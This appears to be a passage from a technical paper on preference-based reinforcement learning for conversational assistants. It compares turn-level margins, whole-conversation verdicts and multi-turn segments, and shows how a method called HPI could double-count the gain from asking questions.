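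Some of these comparisons make little sense to a person, such as whether a good travel itinerary is better than a good bug fix. A margin of zero would mean that the judge is indifferent. An indifferent judge would prefer the itinerary if it improved slightly, but someone who can't compare the two might still have no preference. *Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a model of judges that allows for incomparability, although its judges compare whole trajectories. A contest can't represent incomparability because it assigns a number to every pair.

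A margin between single turns also can't express a verdict on a whole conversation unless the state records everything that affects the verdict. An earlier paper, *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Sequential Decision Making with Preference Feedback* (Drago, Mussi and Metelli, 2025), examines how preferences, utilities that can depend on the whole history, and rewards for single steps are linked. A contest can include verdicts on whole conversations, but this requires a lot of resources.

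Return to the stream of users and add one extra step after each user leaves, with the complete transcript as its state. Let the margin be zero except between two of these final steps, where it equals the judge's margin M(τ, τ′) between the two conversations. If the two assistants' conversations average L and L′ turns, the average margin in the contest is

E[M(τ, τ′)] / [(L + 1)(L′ + 1)]

The denominator is always positive, so one assistant leads in the contest exactly when the judge prefers its conversations on average. For conversations averaging 4 and 9 turns, a lead of 0.2 shrinks to 0.004 but stays positive. The contest therefore has the same solutions as the comparison of whole conversations, including in the earlier example with three writing styles. But HPI now gets one informative score per conversation, as SPO does, and loses the step-level feedback that probably explains its advantage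 on the robots.

Comparing segments of several turns is a compromise. If the state keeps the last few turns, the judge can see whether the assistant contradicted itself or used the answer to a question. But each extra turn multiplies the number of states, and the experiment with the comparison horizon suggests that learning slows as segments get longer. That experiment measured only the drawback of longer segments, because its true margins concerned single steps and averaging over more of them could add no information. A judge of conversations, however, might learn something from the extra turns.

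Comparing segments can also lead HPI to count the same benefit twice if people partly judge how good the decisions were, as Knox and colleagues propose. Suppose the chance of a new subject in the modified toy problem is 0.6, so asking isn't worthwhile. A question loses 1 compared with a plain answer and leads to an average of 1.67 informed answers, which gain a total of 0.83. A judge who credits the question with half of that future gain rates it only 0.58 below a plain answer. HPI then adds the full 0.83 from the later turns and gets a net gain of 0.25, so it learns to ask even though a plain answer would be better.
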